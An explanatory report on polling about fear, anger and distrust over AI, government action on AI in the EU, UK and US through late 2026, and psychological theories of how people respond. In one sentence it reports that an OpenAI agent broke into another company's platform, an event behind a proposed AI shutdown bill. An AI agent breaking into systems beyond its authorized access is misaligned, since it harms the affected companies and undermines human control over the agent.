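# Public Emotional Responses to AI Risk and Perceived Government Inaction

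## What the polls measure and what governments have done about AI

Public reactions to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) include worry about what it may do, a feeling that ordinary people cannot influence it, and distrust of the companies and officials in charge. Many people also believe that their government is doing too little about AI. They can hold this belief, called perceived government inaction, whatever their government has actually done. Researchers want to know how the feelings and the belief are related, and whether they make people more or less willing to support controls on AI.

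In February and March 2026, 65% of adult US citizens said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Another 26% chose "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The 65% figure does not show that these people were afraid of AI, wanted any particular law, or knew what the federal government and their own state had already done.

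### Four kinds of question

Discussions of public "concern about AI" tend to conflate four things. An emotion is how a person feels, such as nervous, angry or hopeful. A judgement of risk is what a person expects AI to do, good or bad. A judgement of government performance compares what officials have done with what the respondent thinks they should have done. A policy preference is support for or opposition to a governance measure, meaning a rule, standard, audit, tax, slowdown or ban that controls how people develop or use AI.

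British polls from 2022 and 2023 include all four. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a 2025 review for the Brookings Institution by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, collects the results.

| Kind of question | What the pollster asked | British answer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | How people feel about AI, with answers such as "nervous", "hopeful" and "excited" | 29% "nervous", the commonest answer | 2023 |
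| Judgement of risk | Whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 48% said that they do | October 2023 |
| Judgement of government performance | Whether the government is doing too little or too much to regulate AI | 60% said too little | September 2023 |
| Policy preference | Agree or disagree: "AI regulation is not needed" | 80% supported regulation | October 2022 |

The numbers come from separate polls with different answer options, so the gaps between them are not exact. A journalist could have cited a real poll to report that three in ten Britons were uneasy about AI, or that eight in ten were. These answers can be consistent, because people can want AI regulated without being frightened of it, just as they want food inspectors without being frightened of food. Someone can also be nervous about AI while thinking that ministers are doing what they can. In the Annenberg survey, a large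 minority of the people who expected AI's effects to be very positive still said that the government had done too little.

Some poll questions don't fit neatly into one category. In a March 2024 American poll about feelings, the most common answers were "cautious" and "concerned", which describe a considered opinion at least as much as an emotion. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which most Americans said AI is developing "too fast", but that answer doesn't show who they think should slow it down. Agree-or-disagree questions have a further weakness, because some respondents agree with almost any statement. This tendency lowers measured support for regulation when the statement is "AI regulation is not needed", and raises measured distrust when the statement is that technology executives cannot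 be trusted to regulate themselves, as in a July 2023 poll of US voters.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) separate what people think about AI from what they feel and what they do, and warn that none of the three translates directly into another. Their database holds about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023, and the vast majority of the questions about public opinion concern what people think. So the evidence on fear and anger rests on far fewer questions than the evidence on beliefs and policy.

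### Samples, weights and margins of error

Pollsters mainly use two kinds of sample, probability and opt-in. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that every adult has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, often members of an online panel who earn small rewards, and pollsters use quotas to make the group resemble the population. The usual calculation of sampling error strictly applies only to probability samples. Using it for an opt-in sample means also assuming that volunteers think like non-volunteers of the same age, sex and education. That assumption is less safe for AI than for most subjects, because people who fill in online surveys for rewards may well use AI more than other people do.

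Both kinds of sample need weighting. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, the pollster counts each of their answers twice and everyone else's slightly less than once. This corrects the balance between groups, but it gives a few people a large influence on the result, so chance can distort it more.

The margin of error puts a number on chance. A margin of 3.5 points means that if the pollster repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95 results in 100 would land within 3.5 points of the answer that the whole population would give. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the formula is

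margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The Annenberg survey had 1,330 respondents, most interviewed online by a research company and a few by telephone. Annenberg calls the sample "nationally representative", a phrase pollsters use for both probability and non-probability samples. A simple random sample of 1,330 people would have a margin of error of at most 2.7 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The published margin is 3.5 points because of adjustments such as weighting. A simple random sample of about 780 people would have the same margin.

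If the same centre repeats the question a year later with a second sample of the same size, the margin of error on the change is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, because each poll has its own error. A rise from 65% to 68% could easily be noise, but a rise to 71% probably isn't. The margin is smaller for very small or very large shares, at about 3 points for an answer that only one person in ten gives. It is larger for subgroups. Among a third of the sample, roughly the size of a party's supporters, a change has to reach 8 or 9 points before it is likely to be more than noise.

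The Brookings review cites an American survey in which scepticism about AI rose by 8 points between December 2024 and March 2025, the feeling of being overwhelmed rose by 6, and excitement fell by 5. If that survey was as precise as Annenberg's, the first two changes are probably real and the fall in excitement is borderline. Changes in long surveys need extra caution, because a pollster who repeats twenty questions will on average find one "significant" change even if nobody has changed their mind. Several small changes in the same direction matter more than any one of them suggests, since three successive rises of 3 points leave the last poll 9 points above the first.

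This arithmetic doesn't cover errors from question wording. Dreksler and colleagues point out in the Brookings review that people give quite different answers about losing their jobs to automation depending on whether the question covers the next five years or a lifetime. A change between two polls is worth interpreting only if the pollsters used the same question, answer options and recruitment method.

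### What governments had done by December 2026

Whether governments have done "too little" about AI depends on the country and on whether a promise, or a law that won't take effect for years, counts as action.

The European Union has done the most to regulate AI through general law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk and phases in its requirements. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and to fine their makers. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

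Britain has a respected AI testing body but no law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, and its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the institute depends on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt unsafe development. It wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, to hold those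 powers.

Ministers have so far preferred to work through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to explore adding protections against AI to that regime, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses. Later that month, Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that the government had tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention such a clause when it summarised the bill on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It described tougher rules for health, energy, water and data centres and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also announced a cabinet committee on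 AI and four "guardrails" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes other countries will adopt: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping the technology out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham called that day "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in the MP Liam Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). People who wanted a frontier AI law could see this as progress or as further delay.

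The United States has no general federal law on AI, and much of the federal effort since 2025 has gone into stopping states from writing their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes these attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws it called "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

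Congress has not passed an AI statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The most closely watched bill is the FRONTIER Act, which one representative from each party introduced in July. It would require independent audits and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into another company's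 platform, and it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The administration chose a voluntary agreement with AI companies over legislation. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company heads signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the ceremony, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That day Trump also signed an executive order on terminology, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026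 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), but they face no penalty for missing either date.

Binding American rules for frontier developers therefore come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) discusses. California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for companies. Legislatures across the country enacted 131 AI laws of all kinds in 2025, according to a technology trade group that wants Congress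 to override many of them. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports on a panel where a Republican legislator from Utah argued that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. When a Californian tells a pollster that "the government" has done too little, it matters whether she means the state or the federal government.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the Congress that convenes in January 2027. The main federal measure on AI between the vote and early December was an export control. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The rule does not address the safety of models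 built in America. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author is rewriting the bill so that it would not override stricter state laws, but her Republican partner has not yet agreed to the changes. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and then Trump's signature. He can veto bills until January 2029, and his administration has opposed binding safety mandates. For these reasons, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings and subpoenas well before any federal code, and warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election.

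## What psychology predicts when people fear a risk and see no action

Americans who want a federal AI law may have to wait for years, and some of them are frightened as well as dissatisfied. Psychologists and political scientists have several theories about what people in that position feel and do, based on research into health campaigns, elections, religion and terrorism. Some of the theories' predictions conflict.

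Ruth, an invented survey respondent, is a 45-year-old legal secretary in a state that has no law on frontier AI. She has read about AI agents breaking into companies' computers, and her employer has started to use software that drafts contracts. She tells a pollster that she is nervous about AI and that the government is doing too little. Depending on the theory, over the next year she might write to her senator, stop reading about AI, come to the government's defence or give up on it.

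### Why the same threat causes fear, anger or resignation

According to appraisal theory, people can feel different emotions about the same threat because they judge differently how likely the harm is, who is responsible and whether anyone can control it. Phillips and Plutzer (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout*, trace the version political scientists use to work by the psychologists Smith and Ellsworth (1985) and Lerner and Keltner (2000, 2001).

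Suppose Ruth thinks that the new software might cost her the job and that nobody can control the outcome. The theory predicts that she will feel fear. If she blames particular people, such as her employer or the politicians who left AI companies alone, and thinks they could have acted differently, it predicts anger. If she is sure that the job will go and that nobody could have saved it, she is likely to feel sad and resigned.

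People who believe the government is doing too little about AI can feel different emotions, depending on why they think it isn't acting. People who think officials could control AI but won't have someone to be angry with, while people who think no government could control it have only the threat to react to. A pollster who asks only whether the government has done enough will record the same answer from both groups.

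Interviews about climate change fit this account. In *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change*, a study of children and young people in two countries, anger was often a response to the inaction of adults and earlier generations. Guilt was more common when participants thought they themselves had done too little.

The emotion also affects what people do next. Fear tends to make them withdraw from a threat, while anger makes them act against whoever they hold responsible. If Ruth mainly blames her employer, she will complain at work, and Congress may never hear from her. It is hard to tell from surveys whether blame or anger came first, because angry people also look for someone to blame.

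### High threat and low efficacy

Health campaigns often try to frighten people into safer behaviour, and sometimes the audience stops listening. Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* to explain why.

In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If either seems low, she ignores the warning. If the threat seems at least moderate, she then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether she could take it.

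A person's response to a warning depends on how serious she thinks the threat is and whether she thinks she can do something effective about it. If she thinks she can, she accepts the message and acts. If she doesn't, she tries to control her fear instead of the danger, so more fear can lead to less action. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary of the model for health communicators, describes people distancing themselves emotionally from the risk or denying it.

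Suppose Ruth rates both flu and AI at 6 out of 7 as threats. She can get a flu vaccine on her lunch break and believes it works, so she rates efficacy at 6 and gets the vaccine. Writing to her senator about AI is just as easy, but she doubts it would change anything, so she rates efficacy at 2. The model predicts that she will skip articles about AI or decide that the risk is hype.

Perceived government inaction matters here because most of what Ruth could do about AI, such as voting, writing letters or signing petitions, works only if officials respond. The less she thinks they are doing, the less she expects these actions to achieve, and the more likely she is to avoid the subject.

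Avoidance would be hard to detect in a poll. A person who copes with fear by deciding that AI is overrated may say a year later that they are "not too worried", the same answer someone who was never worried might give. A fall in measured worry could mean that the government has reassured people or that they have stopped thinking about the risk.

Researchers still argue over whether frightening messages work, but they agree much more about coping advice. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, found that telling people how to deal with a threat helps.

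It is less clear that the model applies to AI. Witte's theory was about health, where people can often protect themselves. Ruth can't make frontier AI safe on her own, so she depends on collective efficacy, meaning what people can do together, or external efficacy, meaning how far the government responds to them. Applying the model to AI assumes that these work the same way as confidence in one's own actions. Climate change raises the same problem, and the findings there are mixed. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes intense anxiety as a possible cause of "eco-paralysis", but cites growing evidence that climate anxiety often leads people to act.

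### Leaning on the government, or on something else

Feeling powerless might also make Ruth think better of the government. According to compensatory control theory, people find randomness uncomfortable, and when they feel unable to control their own lives, they take comfort in believing that something else is in charge. In three experiments reported in *God and the Government*, Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) lowered people's sense of personal control and found that they then defended outside systems of control more strongly. Researchers usually lower this sense of control by asking people to remember a situation in which they had none.

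If the theory is right, feeling powerless should make Ruth want the government to have more authority over AI. It should also make her less willing to believe that the government is idle, because that belief would take away the comfort. One might instead expect people who feel powerless to think the government is useless.

Compensatory control theory predicts that people who have already lost faith in the government will look elsewhere for a sense of order. Kay, Shepherd and colleagues (2010) found in *For God (or) country* that when experiments or real events such as electoral instability lowered people's faith in government, their faith in God rose, and that lower faith in God likewise raised faith in government. Science and the idea of progress can also serve as substitutes. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* predicts that people will turn to conspiracy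 theories as a last resort, because a world run by malicious plotters is not much comfort.

At least one important part of the theory has failed a strict test. Hoogeveen and colleagues ran a registered report, a study whose design a journal reviews before the researchers see any results, and found no evidence that making people feel less control increased their belief in a controlling God. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, they did find an association between feeling less control over life in general and believing in such a God in the United States, but not in the Netherlands. The test was about religion, so the claim about governments may still hold, but it deserves less confidence than the number of early experiments suggests.

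Group-based control theory makes a rival prediction. *To change, but not to preserve!* explains that people who feel powerless as individuals can recover a sense of control as members of a group that gets things done. Ruth might join a union campaign against automation, or abandon the established parties. The evidence that people abandon established parties for this reason is thin. In an experiment that used an economic crisis, *Political change as group-based control* found that people who had thought about lacking control supported the main traditional opposition party less than people who had thought about having it. But those who had thought about lacking control did not differ significantly from a neutral group, so the difference may have come from the people who felt in control.

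### Anxiety, anger and political action

Anxious people look for information and protection. In studies of immigration, public health, climate change and terrorism, Albertson and Gadarian (2015) found that anxious participants were drawn to threatening news and gave more support to policies that promised to keep them safe, sometimes against their party's position. For example, anxiety about climate change increased support among both Republicans and Democrats for policies such as stricter fuel-efficiency standards.

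Anxiety's effect on trust depended on the issue. In two studies of disease, anxiety raised trust in doctors and federal health agencies and didn't lower trust in anyone, even the tax authority. Where people could blame the government's action or inaction for the problem, anxiety raised trust in some politicians and lowered it in others. People anxious about immigration, including Democrats, trusted Republican politicians more and Democratic politicians less, because the public thought Republicans handled immigration better.

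If people see AI as a technical danger, like a pandemic, their anxiety is likely to make them trust experts more, including government scientists who test AI models. If they see it as a political failure, they are likely to lose trust in the people in office and look for someone else who promises protection. In both cases they are likely to support stricter rules, as long as they see the rules as protective. But they may resist an obvious attempt to frighten them. Democrats who wrote about their own worries over immigration moved closer to anxious Republicans on policy, but threatening political advertisements did not change Democrats' positions.

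Anger has a stronger record than anxiety of getting people to take part in politics, at least in the short term. In *Election night's alright for fighting*, Valentino, Brader and colleagues (2011) asked people to write about something in the last presidential campaign that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic. They then asked about five activities, which did not include voting: wearing a campaign button, volunteering, attending a rally, talking to others and donating money. Anger raised participation by nearly a third, and the other two emotions did not, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Anger motivates people to vote, study shows* (2011). Anger was also associated with participation in a 2008 survey and in election surveys from 1980 to 2004, especially among people with more political skills and resources.

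*Emotive participants?* cites similar evidence from Greece during its crisis. In a study by Capelos and Demertzis, anxious people reported little political activity, while angry people reported a lot, including violent protest.

Phillips and Plutzer got a different result for voting. They combined four online surveys of 1,000 Americans each, taken between August 2017 and September 2018, and matched 2,393 of the respondents to official voting records. This avoided relying on people's own reports, since people exaggerate how often they vote and enthusiastic people may exaggerate more. They also accounted for whether each person had voted in the previous election. Worry clearly increased turnout in the 2018 midterms, while the effect of anger depended on what people were angry about. Emotions about recent "politics" had a large effect on turnout, but emotions about stories "recently in the news"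 had none.

Both results could be right. Valentino and colleagues had people write about their anger and, right afterward, asked what they would do, but anger may fade in the months before an election. Voting is also a habit, and worry may break the habit of staying at home. If so, Ruth is more likely to attend a meeting next week if she is angry, and more likely to vote in an election she would normally skip if she is worried. In either case she has to connect AI with politics. A frightening story about a chatbot probably won't affect whether she votes if she doesn't connect it with anything politicians do.

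*Efficacy, emotions and the habit of participation* (Valentino, Gregorowicz and Groenendyk, 2009) used American survey interviews from 1990 to 1992 to study internal efficacy, people's confidence in their own ability to take part in politics. This confidence led to more participation, partly because confident people reacted to policy threats with anger. Fear did not play this role, and the effect was mainly among younger citizens.

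Anger can also do harm when people think nobody is listening. PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* describes research from around the 2024 US presidential election on people who were angry and doubted that government would respond to them. Anger can lower trust in government too, as Kim, Muraoka and colleagues note in a review of earlier work. Ruth's anger may therefore make her both more active and less trusting.

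### Two opposite predictions about distrust

Political scientists and economists make opposite predictions about how distrust will affect Ruth's support for rules on AI.

The political scientist Marc Hetherington expects distrust of government to lower support for government action. Americans' trust in the federal government fell sharply from the 1960s, and so did their support for redistributive programmes such as welfare and food stamps, although they had not become more conservative. Hetherington argues in *Why trust matters* that people still liked many of the programmes' aims but no longer trusted the government to carry them out.

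Hetherington and his co-author Thomas Rudolph refined the argument in an interview with Sides (2015). They describe trust as the willingness to give the government's ideas a chance, and say it matters most when a policy requires people to give something up, including their principles. Under President George W. Bush, liberals who trusted the government were much more likely to support the Iraq war, while conservatives didn't need trust to support a policy they already favoured. During the financial crisis, trust affected support for more government spending but not for tax cuts. So distrust should lower support for AI rules mainly among people who dislike regulation in general or expect the rules to make them give something up.

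Some economists expect distrust to raise support for regulation. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) found that countries where people trust each other less have more regulation, and that distrustful people are more likely to want government control of the economy, even when they know their government is corrupt and ineffective.

Their explanation is a model in which some entrepreneurs are civic and others harm the public, for instance by polluting. In a simplified version, a share *u* of entrepreneurs are uncivic and each does damage *d*, so the expected damage from a new firm is *u* × *d*. Suppose *d* is 100 and a new firm brings benefits of 50. If Ruth thinks one AI company in ten is reckless, she expects damage of 10 and lets the firms operate. If she thinks eight in ten are, she expects damage of 80 and wants rules to keep them out.

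Uncivic people also become officials and demand bribes, so regulation works badly in a distrustful country, but people still prefer it to leaving uncivic firms alone. Heavy regulation makes it less worthwhile to be civic, so one country can get stuck with low trust and many rules while another keeps high trust and few rules. Aghion and colleagues consider their survey evidence consistent with distrust causing the demand for regulation, but not proof of it.

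The two predictions only partly conflict, because Hetherington looked mostly at programmes that the government runs and pays for, while the economists looked at control over businesses. If Ruth distrusts both Washington and AI companies, she might oppose a large new federal agency and support a ban on some uses of AI. But an AI licensing system would both restrain companies and depend on competent officials, so the predictions conflict there. To test them, a survey has to measure trust in government and trust in AI companies separately, and ask about several kinds of policy.

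### What the theories predict about AI

The table lists what each line of research predicts for someone like Ruth and what result would count against it. Polls and experiments on AI can test several of these predictions directly.

| Theory or line of research | Prediction for someone who fears AI and thinks the government idle | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal theory | Anger if she thinks officials could control AI but won't; fear or resignation if she thinks nobody could | People who blame officials are no angrier than people who blame nobody |
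| Extended parallel process model | Avoids the subject and may report less worry over time, unless she sees an action that would work | Frightened people who feel powerless are as engaged as frightened people who feel able to act |
| Compensatory control | Wants the government to have more authority, or turns to another source of order if she has lost faith in it | Making people feel less control doesn't change their view of the government or of any substitute |
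| Group-based control | Turns to groups that can act together, and perhaps away from established parties | Powerless people are no more drawn to such groups than others |
| Anxiety and protection | Reads more threatening news, supports protective rules and trusts whoever seems able to protect her | Making people anxious doesn't raise their support for rules |
| Anger and participation | Takes more political action soon afterwards, especially if she is confident and has the skills | Angry people are no more active than frightened people |
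| Distrust lowers support | Supports government-run AI programmes less, especially if they cost her money or go against her principles | Trust in government makes no difference to support among people who dislike regulation |
| Distrust raises support | Wants strict rules for AI companies even if she thinks officials are incompetent | People who distrust companies want no more regulation than people who trust them |

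Ruth probably won't fit into just one row. She can be angry about her job and frightened of what AI might do to society, and she can avoid the news but still tell a pollster that AI needs more rules. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, so people can withdraw from an issue and still support action on it.

### A precedent in research on climate anxiety

The closest precedent for a study of fear and perceived government inaction on AI is a survey on climate change. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 each in Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States.

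The polling company Kantar ran the survey online between 18 May and 7 June 2021, using opt-in panels with quotas for age, gender and region. About 15,500 people started it. They knew its length in advance but not its subject, so people worried about the climate had no special reason to join. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the study and arranged the data collection, but had no part in the analysis or writing. The combined results weight countries equally, so they don't represent the world's young people.

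Most of the questions had three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "prefer not to say". The researchers asked about 14 emotions, seven negative thoughts, such as "humanity is doomed", and nine beliefs about governments. They also asked how worried people were, and how strongly they felt various emotions about the way governments were responding. They then built four scales:

| Scale | How the researchers built it | Average |
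|---|---|---|
| Negative thoughts about climate change | Number of "yes" answers to seven statements, from 0 to 7 | Not reported in the main text |
| Negative beliefs about government response | Nine statements, each scored 1 or 2, for a total of 9 to 18 | 14.96 |
| Betrayal | Average of six feelings, each scored from 1 to 5: anguished, abandoned, afraid, angry, ashamed and belittled | 2.70 |
| Reassurance | Average of four answers, each scored from 1 to 5, on feeling reassured, valued, protected and hopeful | 2.22 |

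People answered the items within each scale consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers are consistent, was 0.89 for the betrayal scale and 0.82 for the reassurance scale.

Fifty-nine per cent of respondents were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Climate change made 67.3% feel afraid, 56.8% angry and 56.0% powerless. At least 24% must have felt both afraid and angry, because the two shares add up to 124%. Theories that class people as either frightened or angry therefore don't fit the many who are both.

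On climate change, 64.9% of respondents said governments were failing young people across the world, and 58.5% said governments were betraying them or future generations. Only 30.8% said governments were doing enough to avoid a catastrophe. The share who said governments were failing young people ranged from 46.7% in Finland to 79.0% in Brazil.

The wording makes these figures harder to interpret. Hickman and colleagues' questionnaire asked respondents to complete the sentence "I believe that my government is / other governments are...", so they could have been thinking of their own government, foreign governments or both. The researchers chose this wording because young people might be upset by other countries' inaction even if their own country was doing well. But it means the 64.9% can't measure what people think of their own government. In India, 71.4% said that governments were failing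 young people and 50.5% said that governments could be trusted. Some of those who said both may have had different governments in mind for each answer, and others may simply have said "yes" to most statements.

Feelings were also milder than the yes-or-no answers suggest. The average score on the betrayal scale was 2.70, between "a little" (2) and "moderately" (3).

The main finding was that people who felt more distress also tended to be more dissatisfied with governments. Worry had a correlation of 0.43 with the betrayal scale and 0.21 with negative beliefs about governments. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear association. Squaring these correlations shows that worry shared about 18% of its variation with betrayal and 4% with negative beliefs. In a sample of 10,000, even a very weak correlation is statistically significant, so the size of a correlation matters more than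 its significance.

Part of the stronger correlation comes from how the researchers measured betrayal. The betrayal scale includes feeling "afraid" and "anguished", so it measures distress as well as opinions of governments. People who are generally distressed will score high on both betrayal and worry. The scale for negative beliefs doesn't have this problem, and its correlation with worry is half as large. Its correlation with the harm people reported to their daily lives was slightly negative, at −0.1.

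The researchers also checked whether worry could explain the link between feeling betrayed and having negative thoughts about the future. These had a correlation of 0.47, but worried people scored higher on both. A partial correlation estimates what remains among people with the same level of worry:

partial *r* = (*r*<sub>TB</sub> − *r*<sub>TW</sub> × *r*<sub>BW</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>TW</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>BW</sub>²)),

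where T is negative thoughts, B is betrayal and W is worry. With the published correlations, this is (0.47 − 0.48 × 0.43) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.43²)), or about 0.33. The researchers' own figure is 0.32, and the difference is due to rounding. For negative beliefs about governments, the correlation with negative thoughts fell from 0.26 to 0.19. The link got weaker but didn't disappear.

Hickman and colleagues conclude that government failure is contributing to young people's distress. Their survey can't show this, because they questioned each person only once. Inaction may well cause distress, but distressed people may also judge governments more harshly or pay more attention to their failures. Something else could cause both, such as following a lot of climate news, belonging to a political movement or being generally pessimistic. Holding worry constant deals with only one of these possibilities.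 The survey also measured people's beliefs about governments without comparing them with what the governments had done. The University of Bath's press release about the study, *Government inaction on climate change linked to psychological distress in young people*, was even less cautious and called continued inaction "psychologically damaging".

Surveying the same people again can show whether their distress changes, but it can't show how government action affects distress unless some governments act between the surveys and others don't. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* reports a survey of young Australians and a follow-up a year later. Their average distress score fell from 18.77 to 18.19, a small change given the typical spread of about 10 points between people. In the first survey, 71.5% did not believe their own actions were making a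 difference.

No comparable survey on AI seems to exist. Researchers could adapt Hickman and colleagues' questions, but they would need to ask about respondents' own government separately from other governments, and leave questions about fear out of the scale that measures opinions of government. Because AI laws vary by state in the US, researchers could also interview people in several states before and after one state's law takes effect, and see whether distress falls more there than in the others.

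## How many people are worried, afraid or angry about AI

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan institute funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, has the longest American record of feelings about AI. It asks a probability sample of adults whether the growing use of AI in everyday life makes them mainly concerned, mainly excited, or equally concerned and excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results up to a survey of 3,488 people on 22–28 June 2026.

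| Year | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when it jumped by 14 points. Later changes in the national average are too small to interpret, because two surveys of 3,500 people can differ by 2.3 points or more through chance alone. However, concern kept rising among adults under 30 after it had levelled off among older people.

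The comparison with 2021 is slightly inexact because Pew's first question included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", as Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of polls for the website Our World in Data. The difference probably explains little of the rise, because a separate series jumped at the same time. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries every year whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous. The average share who agreed rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics. The list of countries changes from year to year, but those changes could not easily produce a 13-point jump.

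Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) links the jump to the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing fits, but it can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from that of a year of news stories about them.

Two other American pollsters found that opinion worsened again later. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who expected more good fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so many of the new pessimists may have been people who hadn't made up their minds. Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, reports that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026.

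### Why the totals differ

Roser compared five American polls from 2026, all with probability samples, and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in every poll. The size of the gap depended on the question.

The table below includes three of those pollsters, Pew, Quinnipiac and Annenberg, and adds YouGov, Verasight and Navigator Research. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, is a survey by random telephone calls, developed with the university's schools of business and computing. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives further answers from the centre's survey of February and March. YouGov (2026), a polling company, questioned 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on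 18 and 19 June. Verasight sponsored the survey and recruits people both at random, by post and text message, and online. Navigator Research, which published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is the only one of the six pollsters with a political allegiance. It is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messages.

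| Pollster and date (2026) | What people had to choose between | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew), June | More concerned, equally concerned and excited, or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Negative, equal or positive impact on the country over ten years | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Navigator Research, October | More anxious, equally anxious and hopeful, or more hopeful | 40% | 26% | 27% |
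| YouGov, March–April | Negative, neither, or positive effects on society | 46% | 17% | 31% |
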